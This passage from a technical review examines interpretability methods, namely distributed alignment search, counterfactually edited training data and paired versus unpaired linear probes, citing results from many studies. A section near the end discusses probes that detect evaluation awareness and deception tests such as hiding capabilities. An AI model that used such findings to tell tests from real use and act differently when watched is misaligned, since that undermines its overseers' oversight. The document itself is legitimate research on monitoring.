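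Suppose the first entry of the activation is +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, but no later layer uses it. The second entry is always 0 for city sentences, although the model would answer "Yes" if it rose above 0.5. The base is $(-1, 0)$ and the source is $(1, 0)$. Swapping along $a = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

$$h^* = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The answer changes to "Yes", as the hypothesis predicts. But swapping the whole activation gives $(1, 0)$, and the answer remains "No". The difference in the first entry has affected the second, which now has a value that no city sentence produces.

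DAS is prone to this because its loss depends only on the output. In the example, the diagonal direction has the largest effect, so the search would choose it. A swap along the mean difference, $(2, 0)$, correctly does nothing. The problem also occurs in subspaces with more than one dimension.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that Makelov and others define an illusion too broadly. Even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition, they argue, so a test based on it can reject explanations that Makelov and others would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and others trained and evaluated the subspaces.

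The reply is a good reason not to dismiss every subspace that includes an unused direction, but it doesn't remove the risk shown in the example. Swapping the whole activation as well is a practical precaution. If swapping the subspace has a much larger effect than swapping the whole activation, the subspace probably works through something dormant. Merin's experiment showed no sign of this problem, since swapping the country subspace had slightly less effect than swapping the whole activation at the city's name, and no effect at the end of the prompt. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses the broader problem of swaps that produce activations unlike the model's own.

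### Maps that do the computing

DAS can only rotate the activation before swapping, which is a linear operation. The definition of a causal model doesn't require this limit. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, one can map any neural network to any algorithm, so a perfect match would give no information about the network.

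Suppose an early layer's activation for one of the city sentences contains only "Lyon" and "Poland", and the model doesn't compare them until later. A sufficiently complicated map could turn this activation into "Lyon" and "false". If someone then replaces "false" with "true" and maps the result back, the activation contains "Lyon" and "France", and the model answers "Yes". The map did the comparison, but the result makes it look as if the early layer already carried truth.

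If the activation only adds up separate effects of the two words, a single linear direction can't separate true sentences from false ones in a crossed set, because no sum of word effects ranks the true ones above the false ones. The restriction to linear maps is therefore useful, but it assumes that models store variables linearly. If they don't, DAS will miss variables that are there. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because, without the restriction, they see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

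This problem already affects benchmark results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which used the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, reports that methods with nonlinear components located variables substantially better. The models may store some variables nonlinearly, or the nonlinear maps may be performing more of the computation themselves. Testing the same methods on an untrained network or a control task would help distinguish these explanations, because a map that scores well there must be performing the computation itself.

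### Confounded pairs mislead interventions too

Interventions can show that a direction has an effect without showing what it represents. In the Lyon pair, a subspace that carries only the country would pass the test. Swapping "France" into the base would let later layers match Lyon with France and output "Yes", the same result as if the swap had carried truth. As with "wonderful" and "awful", more pairs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two explanations.

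Source sentences about other cities can distinguish between some of these interpretations. The table gives the predicted answer for the base sentence "The city of Lyon is in Poland".

| Source | Swap carries truth | Country only | City only | Both words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lyon is in France | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Warsaw is in Poland | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Warsaw is in France | No | Yes | Yes | No |

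With the first source alone, the predictions are the same whether the subspace carries truth or country. The other two sources distinguish these cases. But if the subspace carries both words, the predictions match those for truth in every row, so true-or-false answers can't distinguish a subspace that carries both words from one that carries truth.

The DAS paper contains a real case of this. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a 256-dimensional subspace for whether the first word implies the second, with 100% accuracy. They then trained a second rotation to split this subspace into parts for the individual words, and those parts scored up to 98%. The subspace therefore mostly represented the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. The same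 test on the network that compared objects scored about 50%, which is chance, so that network's subspace did represent equality.

Different causal models can score equally well. In the BERT experiment, a causal model whose only variable was the identity of the first word also reached 96%. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether explanations of this kind are unique.

Mueller and colleagues make the same point about the choice of source. In one of their tasks, a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the source replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests whether the model ranks "Mary" above a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name. Their multiple-choice sources change the order of the options or the letters that label them, which can separate a subspace for the position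 of the right answer from one for its letter.

The copied digits caused a similar error in Merin's arithmetic problems, where they made it seem that the model had computed an intermediate result before writing anything. Each problem defined this result as the sum or difference of two digits. Swapping the directions for the result at the end of that equation, before the model had written anything, changed what it later wrote in 30% of pairs. But these directions overlapped with those for the second digit. Swapping the digit's directions alone changed the written result in 96% of pairs, and swapping the result's directions after removing the overlap changed it in only 2%.

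Removing the overlap can make the test miss a value that the model uses. Merin repeated the test in five small transformers that were known to use a computed value, with projections that left only 26% to 44% of the value's directions. The clamp then detected the value in three of the five. In a fourth, it classed the value as unused, although the same clamp without the projection changed the answer in 97% of pairs.

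## Text classifiers trained on counterfactual pairs

Before pair-trained probes became common, researchers tested whether edited pairs remove confounds from ordinary text classifiers. In this method, called counterfactually augmented data, people edit each training text until a different label fits, and the classifier trains on both the originals and the edits. Unlike probing, this training changes the model's own weights. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2021 and uses models such as BERT, which are small by current standards.

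### Edited film reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Some workers swapped adjectives, while others made praise sarcastic or changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". This produced 2,440 pairs of original and edited reviews, including 1,707 for training and 488 for testing. Reviews rarely had one obvious edit. When two people edited the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only about a quarter.

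The table gives accuracy in percent for a linear classifier on weighted word counts and for BERT.

| Training reviews | Linear, original tests | Linear, edited tests | BERT, original tests | BERT, edited tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 edits | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
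| About 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,707 edits | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

The third and fourth rows are the fair comparison because their training sets are the same size. Training on pairs lowered the linear classifier's accuracy by 1.4 points on ordinary reviews and raised it by 33 points on edited ones. The classifier trained on originals had treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. Editors left such words unchanged, so in the combined data the words appeared with both labels and lost their weight. Collecting more originals barely helped. In the last row, most originals have no edited partner and keep their correlations, which probably explains why the linear classifier's accuracy on edited reviews is only 76.2%.

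The same pool of workers, following the same instructions, edited both the training and test reviews, so part of the gain could come from learning how these workers edit. Accuracy on text from other sources is better evidence that the pairs help. Kaushik and colleagues tested five classifiers on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, and training on the pairs gave higher accuracy than training on an equal number of original reviews in 14 of 15 comparisons. On Yelp, the linear classifier's accuracy rose from 81.8% to 87.6% and BERT's from 85.3% to 89.4%.

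They also edited SNLI, a dataset in which each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right 69% of the time, about twice the rate of always guessing the most common label. For each of 1,666 training items, workers edited the premise twice and the hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels. With the originals, this gave 8,330 items, in which the same hypothesis often appears with all three labels. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on them was right on 44.0% of ordinary items, compared with 60.2% for one trained on an unedited sample of the same size. For BERT, which saw both sentences, training on the 8,330 items raised accuracy on items with an edited premise from 44.6% to 64.6% but lowered it on ordinary items from 77.8%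 to 73.5%.

### Why a classifier uses a confound at all

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offered an explanation based on linear regression. A hidden common cause $z$ affects both a valid cue $x_1$ and a spurious cue $x_2$, but only $x_1$ affects the label $y$. With all coefficients set to 1 for simplicity,

$$x_1 = z + u_1, \qquad x_2 = z + u_2, \qquad y = x_1 + u_y,$$

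where $z$ and the $u$ terms are independent with variance 1. If the regression sees $x_1$ exactly, $x_2$ adds nothing and gets a weight of zero. If it sees $x_1$ only with added noise, $x_2$ helps to estimate $x_1$ and gets some weight.

| What the regression sees | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cues exactly | 1 | 0 |
| Noise of variance 1 on $x_1$ | 0.60 | 0.20 |
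| Noise of variance 1 on both | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Noise on $x_1$, but edits set $x_1$ independently of $z$ | 0.67 | 0 |

(The last row assumes that the edits leave the variance of $x_1$ unchanged.) Editing cuts the link between $x_1$ and $z$, so $x_2$ no longer carries information about the label, however noisy $x_1$ is. Kaushik and colleagues argue that the imperfect features a network learns from limited data have an effect similar to this noise, although text itself isn't noisy in this sense. They also consider a model in which the label causes the cues, as a reviewer's opinion causes the wording. In that model, the spurious cue gets some weight even without noise, and editing removes that weight in the same way.

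If the edited words are the valid cues, adding noise to them should push a classifier towards spurious cues and lower its accuracy most on unfamiliar data. Noise on the other words should do the opposite. To test this, Kaushik and colleagues took the 1,707 original training reviews and randomly replaced either the words that editors had changed or the words they had left alone, then tested the classifiers on clean reviews. The table shows accuracy in percent after they replaced all the words of one kind.

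| Classifier and test reviews | No noise | Noise on edited words | Noise on unedited words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, film reviews | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| Linear, Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 |
| BERT, film reviews | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| BERT, Yelp | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |

The linear classifier behaved as predicted. It improved slightly on Yelp after losing every unedited word, although these make up most of a review. BERT fit the prediction less well, since its accuracy on Yelp rose to 85.4% with a tenth of the unedited words replaced but then fell as the noise increased. When an attention-based network chose the words instead of people, the contrast disappeared, and the linear classifier scored 75.9% and 74.4% on Yelp. This supports the claim that human editors identify the valid cues better than the network's attention does.

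The automatic editors of the time were also a poor substitute for human editors. Kaushik and colleagues used four of them to reverse the sentiment of the reviews and trained four kinds of classifier on the results. Training on human edits beat training on an equal number of unedited reviews in all 12 comparisons on outside data, while training on automatic edits did so in only 8 of 48.

### No gain at equal size

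On inference, the benefit did not extend to new sources of text. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, on three sets: the roughly 8,300 originals and edits, 8,300 unedited SNLI items, and the 1,700 originals alone. They tested on MNLI, which has the same task with text from ten other sources. Training on the originals and edits worked better than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of unedited items. If editing an item takes as long as writing a new one, as earlier work they cite suggests, there is little reason to collect edits as training data.

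Lack of variety is one likely cause. The augmented set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the plain set, because an edit repeats most of its original. This repetition holds the context constant within a pair, but it means fewer different texts fit into a training set of a given size.

The edits also made one confound worse. In a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the right answer unchanged, models trained on the augmented data were less accurate than models trained on either of the other sets. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened an existing link between negation and contradiction. Joshi and He (2021) later supported this in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, finding that hypotheses with a negation were labelled as contradictions more often in the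 augmented data than in the originals. The edited words had become a confound, as "not" does when someone makes every false sentence by inserting it.

### Two valid cues, one of them edited

Joshi and He identified another problem that arises even when every edit is correct. An edit leaves confounds unchanged, but it usually leaves some valid evidence unchanged too, and training on the pair discourages the classifier from using either. In one of their examples, the premise mentions two children eating a pizza. An editor can make the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If all editors change the verb, the number occurs equally often with both labels, and the classifier learns to ignore it.

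Suppose film reviews have two valid cues, the adjectives and the star rating, and one confound, the genre. Each of the three is a number that averages +1 in positive reviews and −1 in negative ones, with independent noise of variance 1. A linear classifier trained on the original reviews weights all three equally. If editors reverse both the adjectives and the rating, only the genre's weight drops to zero in a classifier trained on the resulting pairs. If they reverse only the adjectives, the rating's weight also drops to zero, because the same rating then occurs with both labels.

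| Test reviews | Originals only (1, 1, 1) | Both cues edited (1, 1, 0) | Only adjectives edited (1, 0, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genre predicts the label as in training | 96% | 92% | 84% |
| Genre unrelated to the label | 88% | 92% | 84% |
| Genre predicts the opposite label | 72% | 92% | 84% |
| Genre and adjectives uninformative, only the rating helps | 72% | 76% | 50% |

Incomplete edits protect against a reversed confound, but here they do worse than no edits when the confound is merely uninformative. Joshi and He prove a general result of this kind for least-squares regression. They measure how far a model's scores are from those of an ideal model that uses all the valid cues and no spurious ones. In their setting, the confound is as strong as the valid cues together, and incomplete edits are worse than none if the edited cues make up less than about 77% of the valid signal (measured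 by squared class means). The proof omits the correlation between valid cues that arises because they all follow the label. Including it lowers the threshold to 50%, but incomplete edits can still be worse than none.

To test this on real data, they sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type. The baseline was trained on 1,400 unedited examples. Each column shows percent accuracy on pairs with one type of edit.

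| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain items | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Pairs with inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Both kinds of pairs helped with their own type of edit and hurt with every other type in the table. But pairs in which editors replaced whole phrases transferred better, and on a dataset of yes/no questions, replacing words improved accuracy on every type of edit tested. The harm on SNLI mostly disappeared when only a tenth of the 7,000 training items were edited, since the unedited items still contained the other cues.

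With the total fixed at 1,400 items, accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He included more types of edits. But collecting more edits from the same workers brought diminishing returns, and plain data overtook the pairs at around 2,000 items. Better pretraining also reduced the benefit of the pairs. On MNLI, they raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

### Work since 2025

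Edits are now cheap because language models write most of them, but recent results resemble the older ones. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that adding edits from a prompted model raised accuracy on edited test pairs from 62.8% to 68.7%, but ordinary accuracy only from 87.2% to 87.6%. Edits based on a word list slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. Lack of variety also remains a problem. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) found that edited chest X-rays looked better than newly generated ones but were less diverse when few labelled images were available, and that the newly generated ones then produced better classifiers.

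Two newer methods target a known confound. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds the two-word phrases most strongly tied to a label. A language model then edits the premise so that the same hypothesis, including the phrase, gets a different label. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) instead edits the confound in the test text, for instance by reversing or removing every sign of a person's gender. Both methods require the confound to be identified first, whereas minimal edits originally appealed to researchers because they also remove confounds nobody has thought of. For reward models, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a method that needs a list of relevant qualities but no list of confounds. It combines pairs that differ in one relevant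 quality with pairs labelled as ties, many of which match two answers with a question that neither addresses. The ties teach the model not to reward features such as bullet points when the content doesn't fit the question.

### Frozen activations

A probe that uses the mean within-pair difference also neglects unedited cues. In the additive model, whatever an edit leaves unchanged is part of the context $c_i$, so subtraction cancels it, whether it is a confound or good evidence. The explanation based on noise also applies to probes, because an activation may represent the target property imperfectly, and a probe trained on unpaired examples can then improve its score by using a confound.

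The linear classifiers in these studies are the most similar to probes, since they also put weights on fixed features. But word counts keep every cue separate, while a language model may already have combined several cues into one direction. If "wonderful" and "8 stars out of 10" both move the activation along a common sentiment direction, a probe trained only on edited adjectives will also respond to ratings. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons and applied them to Spanish words, and their results suggest that larger models do combine cues for truth in this way. This can't be assumed, though, because probes trained on affirmative sentences fail on negated ones in early layers.

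Results that depend on changing the model's weights don't carry over to linear probes. Fine-tuning on SNLI edits can teach BERT to compare the premise with the hypothesis, but a probe can use that comparison only if the activation already encodes it linearly. The loss of variety that Huang and colleagues measured should matter less to a probe, because the frozen model has already learned what the words mean. Variety in the edits still matters, and it can be tested as Joshi and He did, by training on pairs with one type of edit and testing on pairs with another.

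## Probes trained on pairs compared with probes trained on unpaired examples

Researchers could compare text classifiers fairly by training them on equal numbers of edited and unedited texts. In those comparisons, pairs helped with reviews from other sources but not with natural language inference. Comparing probes fairly requires more than equal numbers of texts, because a probe trained on pairs and one trained on unpaired examples may also differ in which token they read, how many labels they need, and whether they receive both members of a pair when in use. Any of these differences can change the score even if pairing itself has no effect.

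### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using their fine-tuned models, which judge statements as one of two characters named in the prompt. In the addition task, Alice is always right, while Bob believes that the first digit of every sum is one higher than it is. The models learn to call "3 + 29 = 32" true for Alice and false for Bob, who thinks the answer is 42. Both characters reject any answer other than 32 or 42, so Bob's answers aren't the reverse of Alice's. Bob makes different mistakes in other tasks. For example, he judges a review to be positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

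On prompts with Alice, the right answer and the answer the model is about to give are nearly always the same. A probe trained on these prompts could learn to read either one, and the labels can't be used to tell which. The two answers often differ on prompts with Bob, so those prompts can be used to tell which one the probe reads.

In a harder test, the difficulty changes too, so the probe trains on Alice's easy questions and then has to classify Bob's hard ones. In the first version of the paper, an addition problem was easy if the shorter of the two numbers had at most two digits, and hard if it had at least four.

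The final version of the paper measures success by the share of the performance gap that a probe recovers:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{Alice}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}}.$$

Each of the Alice and Bob terms is the AUROC of the model's own answers, measured against the truth, when that name is in the prompt. A share of 0 means the probe does no better than the model's answers with Bob in the prompt, and a share of 1 means it does as well as the model's answers with Alice in the prompt. The table gives averages over tasks.

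| Method | Training data | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | Unpaired | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Difference-in-means | Unpaired | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Unpaired | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression | Contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Difference-in-means | Contrast pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Contrast-consistent search | Contrast pairs, no labels | 0.66 | 0.54 |

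Among probes trained with labels, those trained on contrast pairs did better for both methods and on both tests, but the gains were modest. In the first test, the model's own answers had an average AUROC of 0.89 as Alice and 0.53 as Bob, so logistic regression's rise from 0.81 to 0.89 corresponds to a rise in AUROC from about 0.82 to 0.85. Logistic regression did better with pairs on 9 of the 11 tasks in that test, so the gain doesn't come from a single unusual task.

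### A different token

Mallen and colleagues used the same questions for both kinds of probe, with one label per question. They also chose layers by the same rule, using only prompts like those in the training data. But the probes read different tokens. The unpaired probes read the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. For the paired probes, they appended the true and the false answer word to the prompt and read the activations at those two words.

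The answer token alone could explain the gain. In the first version of the paper, probes at the end of the prompt mostly tracked the truth in the middle layers but often tracked Bob's answers in later ones. Logistic regression on contrast pairs tracked Bob's answers less. At the end of the prompt, late layers compute the model's answer, so a probe there can easily pick up what the model will say. They no longer have to do this once the answer is part of the text. An unpaired probe trained on the answer token, with only one completion per question, would separate the effect of the token from the effect of the pairing.

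The paired probes also take both activations joined into one input, rather than subtracting one from the other. If the order of the two halves were random, this would amount to fitting a direction to the differences, by the earlier algebra for concatenated activations. Here the order is fixed, with one half always coming from "True" and the other from "False", and the label records whether the statement is true. The sum of the two activations can then help as well, because the model may have computed whether 3 + 29 is 32 before it processes either answer. The result is evidence that using both completions helps, but it doesn't show that differencing helps.

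These probes also need both completions when they are used. This requirement is easy to meet when the two answers are "True" and "False", since anyone can append both without knowing which is right. It is a much greater limitation in a case like Merin's copied digits, which a probe could read well relative to other versions of the same prompt but poorly from one prompt alone.

Appendix F of the final version warns that the position of the answer word in a contrast pair lies outside the fine-tuning data, so the activations there depend on how the fine-tuned model handles unfamiliar input. Mallen and colleagues therefore advise caution about the paired results and consider this a limitation of any method that needs contrast pairs. The unfamiliar position could have raised the paired scores, or it could just as well have lowered them by making the truth harder to read.

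### Why the ranking changed

The conclusion was different in the first version of the paper, which covered only addition. There, unpaired difference-in-means transferred best from easy to hard questions.

| Method in the first version | AUROC, Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
| --- | --- |
| Difference-in-means, unpaired | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression, unpaired | 0.74 |
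| Linear discriminant analysis, unpaired | 0.73 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 |
| First principal component of the differences | 0.69 |

The later results are consistent with this but show that addition is unusual. In the final version, unpaired difference-in-means still beats unpaired logistic regression on addition when the test changes only the character, recovering 0.92 of the gap compared with 0.76. It loses on sentiment, inference, multiplication and several other tasks, so anyone choosing a method from the first version would have picked one that suits addition but does worse on average.

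Mallen and colleagues also tested how much each direction affects the model's answers by reflecting activations across the plane perpendicular to it. Reflecting along the mean difference changed the answers more than reflecting along the logistic regression or discriminant analysis directions. They suggest this may help explain why the mean difference is more robust to distribution shift. But the mean difference has little or no advantage in robustness over logistic regression in the final averages (0.69 against 0.68 in one test, 0.76 against 0.81 in the other).

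The first version also tested whether the methods that don't use labels benefit from a wider range of training questions. Adding Bob's prompts and the hard questions to the training data lowered the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.53 for contrast-consistent search and from 0.69 to 0.57 for the principal component. Both methods worked better when trained on only the easy, truthful questions, for which labels are available anyway.

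### Crossing format with context

Researchers have trained both kinds of probe for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Devbunova calls the two training methods in her study "standard" and "paired", but the "paired" method uses a factorial design that crosses a prompt's format with its context, rather than minimal pairs.

| | Test | Ordinary use |
| --- | --- | --- |
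| Benchmark format | Questions from three benchmarks | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free text | First lines of dialogues from a reasoning dataset | User requests |

The standard probe, trained only on the benchmark questions and the unaltered user requests, labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Training on all four cells reduced this to 7.2%.

Some additional checks make the diagnosis of the standard probe quite convincing. At each of the five layers with published figures, the probe labelled between 94.3% and 94.6% of the rewritten requests as tests, so choosing another of these layers wouldn't have helped. When DeepSeek-V3, the language model that did the rewriting, gave the requests an academic tone but left them as free text, the probe labelled almost none of them as tests, so it was evidently responding to the template and not to formal language.

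A flaw in the rewriting at first hid much of this effect. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in the answer to the multiple-choice question it had written, and the probe then labelled only 55% to 70% of these rewrites as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, the probe labelled 94% to 95% of them as tests.

The second probe's success is harder to judge, because its test set came from the same four cells as its training data. The rewritten requests come from the same pool as the free-text ones, and the paper describes an ordinary 80/20 split, which could put a request in the training set and its rewrite in the test set. Unlike the partners in Kirin's preference pairs, a request and its rewrite have the same label, so this leak would raise the score.

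The safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, which were new sources for both probes, consist of harmful requests that researchers wrote to find out whether models comply. Neither probe labelled any of these 920 prompts as a test, so training on the four cells did not teach the second probe to recognize tests in general. A stricter experiment would train the probe on three cells and evaluate it on the fourth, a combination of format and context absent from its training data.

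### Evaluation awareness from a few pairs

Two other studies did use minimal pairs and tested the resulting probes on ordinary prompts. For *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) wrote 203 questions like "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" and completed each with opposite answers, such as "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". The probe is the mean difference between Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations on the two completions.

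Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on prompts from tests and from ordinary use, taken from an existing dataset on situational awareness. The probe at the best layer had an AUROC of 0.816. Classifying by prompt length gave 0.584, counting special characters 0.598, and a random direction at the same layer 0.517. The comparison slightly favors the probe, because they chose the best of 80 layers by its score on this dataset but did not select the random direction by its score.

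Nguyen and colleagues also trained a probe on 612 items about plain facts, such as whether cells are the units of life, and it had an AUROC of 0.795 on the same test. This casts more doubt on what the 0.816 means, because those items have nothing to do with evaluation. Like the questions about testing, they contrast two answers to a yes/no question, and most of the first probe's success could come from that contrast. Nguyen and colleagues balanced the letters A and B across their training sets, but in their example the word "Yes" still goes with being tested. Balancing that too would require questions such as "Are you talking to a real user?"

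The probe labelled most prompts from three of four deception tests as tests, including all of those about insider trading and 94.2% of those about hiding capabilities. It labelled 37% of the fourth set, which contained short, realistic scenarios, as tests. These results are consistent with the probe detecting a model's sense of being tested, but also with it detecting format. Nguyen and colleagues read the prompts with extreme scores and noticed that those labelled as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that the probe tended to label users' own mathematics questions as tests.

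Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used only 16 pairs in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one presents it as coming from a real user and the other as coming from an AI evaluator. The direction is the mean difference between their activations at the last token. The researchers tested it in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using 100 user requests and 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark in each test. The AUROC was above 0.7 at every model's best layer but below chance at several other layers, particularly in the Olmo models. In the largest model, it was about 0.8 in the first few layers and close to chance after that.

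Sixteen pairs are very few for estimating a mean vector with thousands of entries. With the invented noise from the earlier precision example and a target direction of length 10, the cosine between the estimate and the target would be only about 0.40. The actual differences between these pairs are probably more parallel than in that example, but that may be because the framing uses similar words each time. Instruction pairs for deception have the same problem, though probes trained on them did transfer to lies told without instructions to lie.

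Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their test prompts differ in topic, style and length. They argue that the direction is unlikely to reflect these differences because the training pairs hold style and content fixed. This is a good argument about where the direction came from, but it doesn't extend to the test scores, because the score of a single text still includes a contribution from its context. If user requests and benchmark prompts have different average contexts, and the direction isn't exactly perpendicular to that difference, format and topic will affect the AUROC even if the training pairs were perfect.

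Steering gives some evidence that the direction relates to evaluation. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the evaluator side, Qwen3-8B talked about being evaluated much more often, and its average rating for such remarks rose by up to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. But a trace of the word "evaluator" in the direction could have the same effect. Without steering, the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention being evaluated. The rank correlation was below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models the probe's highest correlation was lower than that of random directions.

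Neither study trained a probe on unpaired examples for the same test, so neither can show what the pairs contributed. An easy next step would be to run both pair-trained probes on Devbunova's rewritten requests. If the probes also classified 94% of the requests as tests, training on minimal pairs would not have reduced the reliance on format.

### Isolating the bug in a program

Pairs can also be more or less minimal, so researchers can test whether tighter pairs give better directions. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tested this on programs in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. Each of their loose pairs contains a benchmark's reference solution to a programming task and a language model's failed attempt at it. The two programs may differ in algorithm, variable names and much else besides the mistake.

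Ribeiro and colleagues made tight pairs by applying one small edit to the reference solution, such as changing "a + b" to "a - b". They ran the benchmark's tests on each edited program and kept only those that failed, which left 27,928 programs for the BigCodeBench benchmark and 4,566 for HumanEval. In a second variant, they also had a language model rewrite the faulty programs without changing their behaviour, and kept the rewrites that still failed in the same way. These rewrites were meant to stop the direction from relying on names or length.

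They then fitted directions to the tight pairs and ran the same test as for the loose pairs, using the directions to pick the correct program from four candidates. The tight pairs gave no improvement. On BigCodeBench, the direction separated new tight pairs with high accuracy but didn't carry over to the benchmark's own candidates.

One likely reason is that language models fail in other ways than by getting a single operator wrong. A direction fitted to small edits may detect a line that doesn't fit its surroundings, while a model's failed attempt is often coherent code that solves a slightly different problem. Joshi and He similarly found that training on one type of text edit could hurt performance on others. The second variant may also have added a confound, because the language model rewrote only the faulty programs. Its style then correlates with the label, as an editor's does when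 the editor rewrites only one side of a pair.

The loose pairs might also have had an unfair advantage. They contrast a reference solution with a model's attempt, and if the correct candidate in the test is usually the reference solution too, a direction could score well by detecting how reference solutions look. The results under distribution shift give some reason to suspect this. The table shows how often the mean difference picked the right BigCodeBench candidate in Mistral-7B, using activations averaged over the program. Random guessing would score 25%.

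| Source of the loose training pairs | Correct choices |
| --- | --- |
| BigCodeBench | 73.5% |
| MBPP+, another set of Python tasks | 36.3% |
| Tasks written entirely by a language model | 24.6% |

The change of tasks may explain part of the drop, but a direction that represented correctness in general should have done better than chance in the last row.

In the code study, the mean difference generally beat the first principal component of the differences on both benchmarks. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, also ranks difference-in-means among the best detection methods, but it doesn't test whether pairing the examples helps. In the code study, the choice between the last token and the average over the program explained 20% of the variation in accuracy on BigCodeBench, compared with 14% for the fitting method. The average was better on BigCodeBench and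 the last token on HumanEval. The choice of token can therefore matter more than the fitting method, which is another reason not to credit pairing for the gain in the quirky models.

### What the comparisons hold equal

| Study | Comparison | Held equal | Shift | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mallen and colleagues | Logistic regression, unpaired or on contrast pairs | Questions, labels, layer rule; not the token | Easy and truthful to hard and untruthful | 0.68 or 0.75 of the gap recovered |
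| Mallen and colleagues | Difference-in-means, unpaired or on contrast pairs | As above | As above | 0.69 or 0.72 of the gap recovered |
| Devbunova | Two cells or all four cells of format and context | Model, token, classifier; not the examples | New format for the first probe, none for the second | 94.5% or 7.2% of rewritten requests labelled as tests |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 203 questions with opposite answers, or prompt length | Test prompts | Questions about testing to real prompts | AUROC of 0.816 or 0.584 |
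| Heidari and colleagues | 16 framing pairs, or random directions | Model, layers, token | Framing sentences to real prompts | AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Loose or tight pairs of programs | Test candidates, fitting set-up | Small edits to models' own failures | No gain from tight pairs |

None of these studies breaks up the pairs while keeping everything else the same. Shuffling the partners doesn't change the mean difference, so an experiment on the effect of pairing would have to change which texts are in the training set or use a fitting method that depends on the pairing.

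Suppose someone has 1,000 checked pairs. Four probes, all reading the same token, would separate the possible causes:

| Training data | Fit |
| --- | --- |
| Both members of 500 pairs | Conditional logistic regression on the differences |
| Both members of the same 500 pairs | Ordinary logistic regression on single activations |
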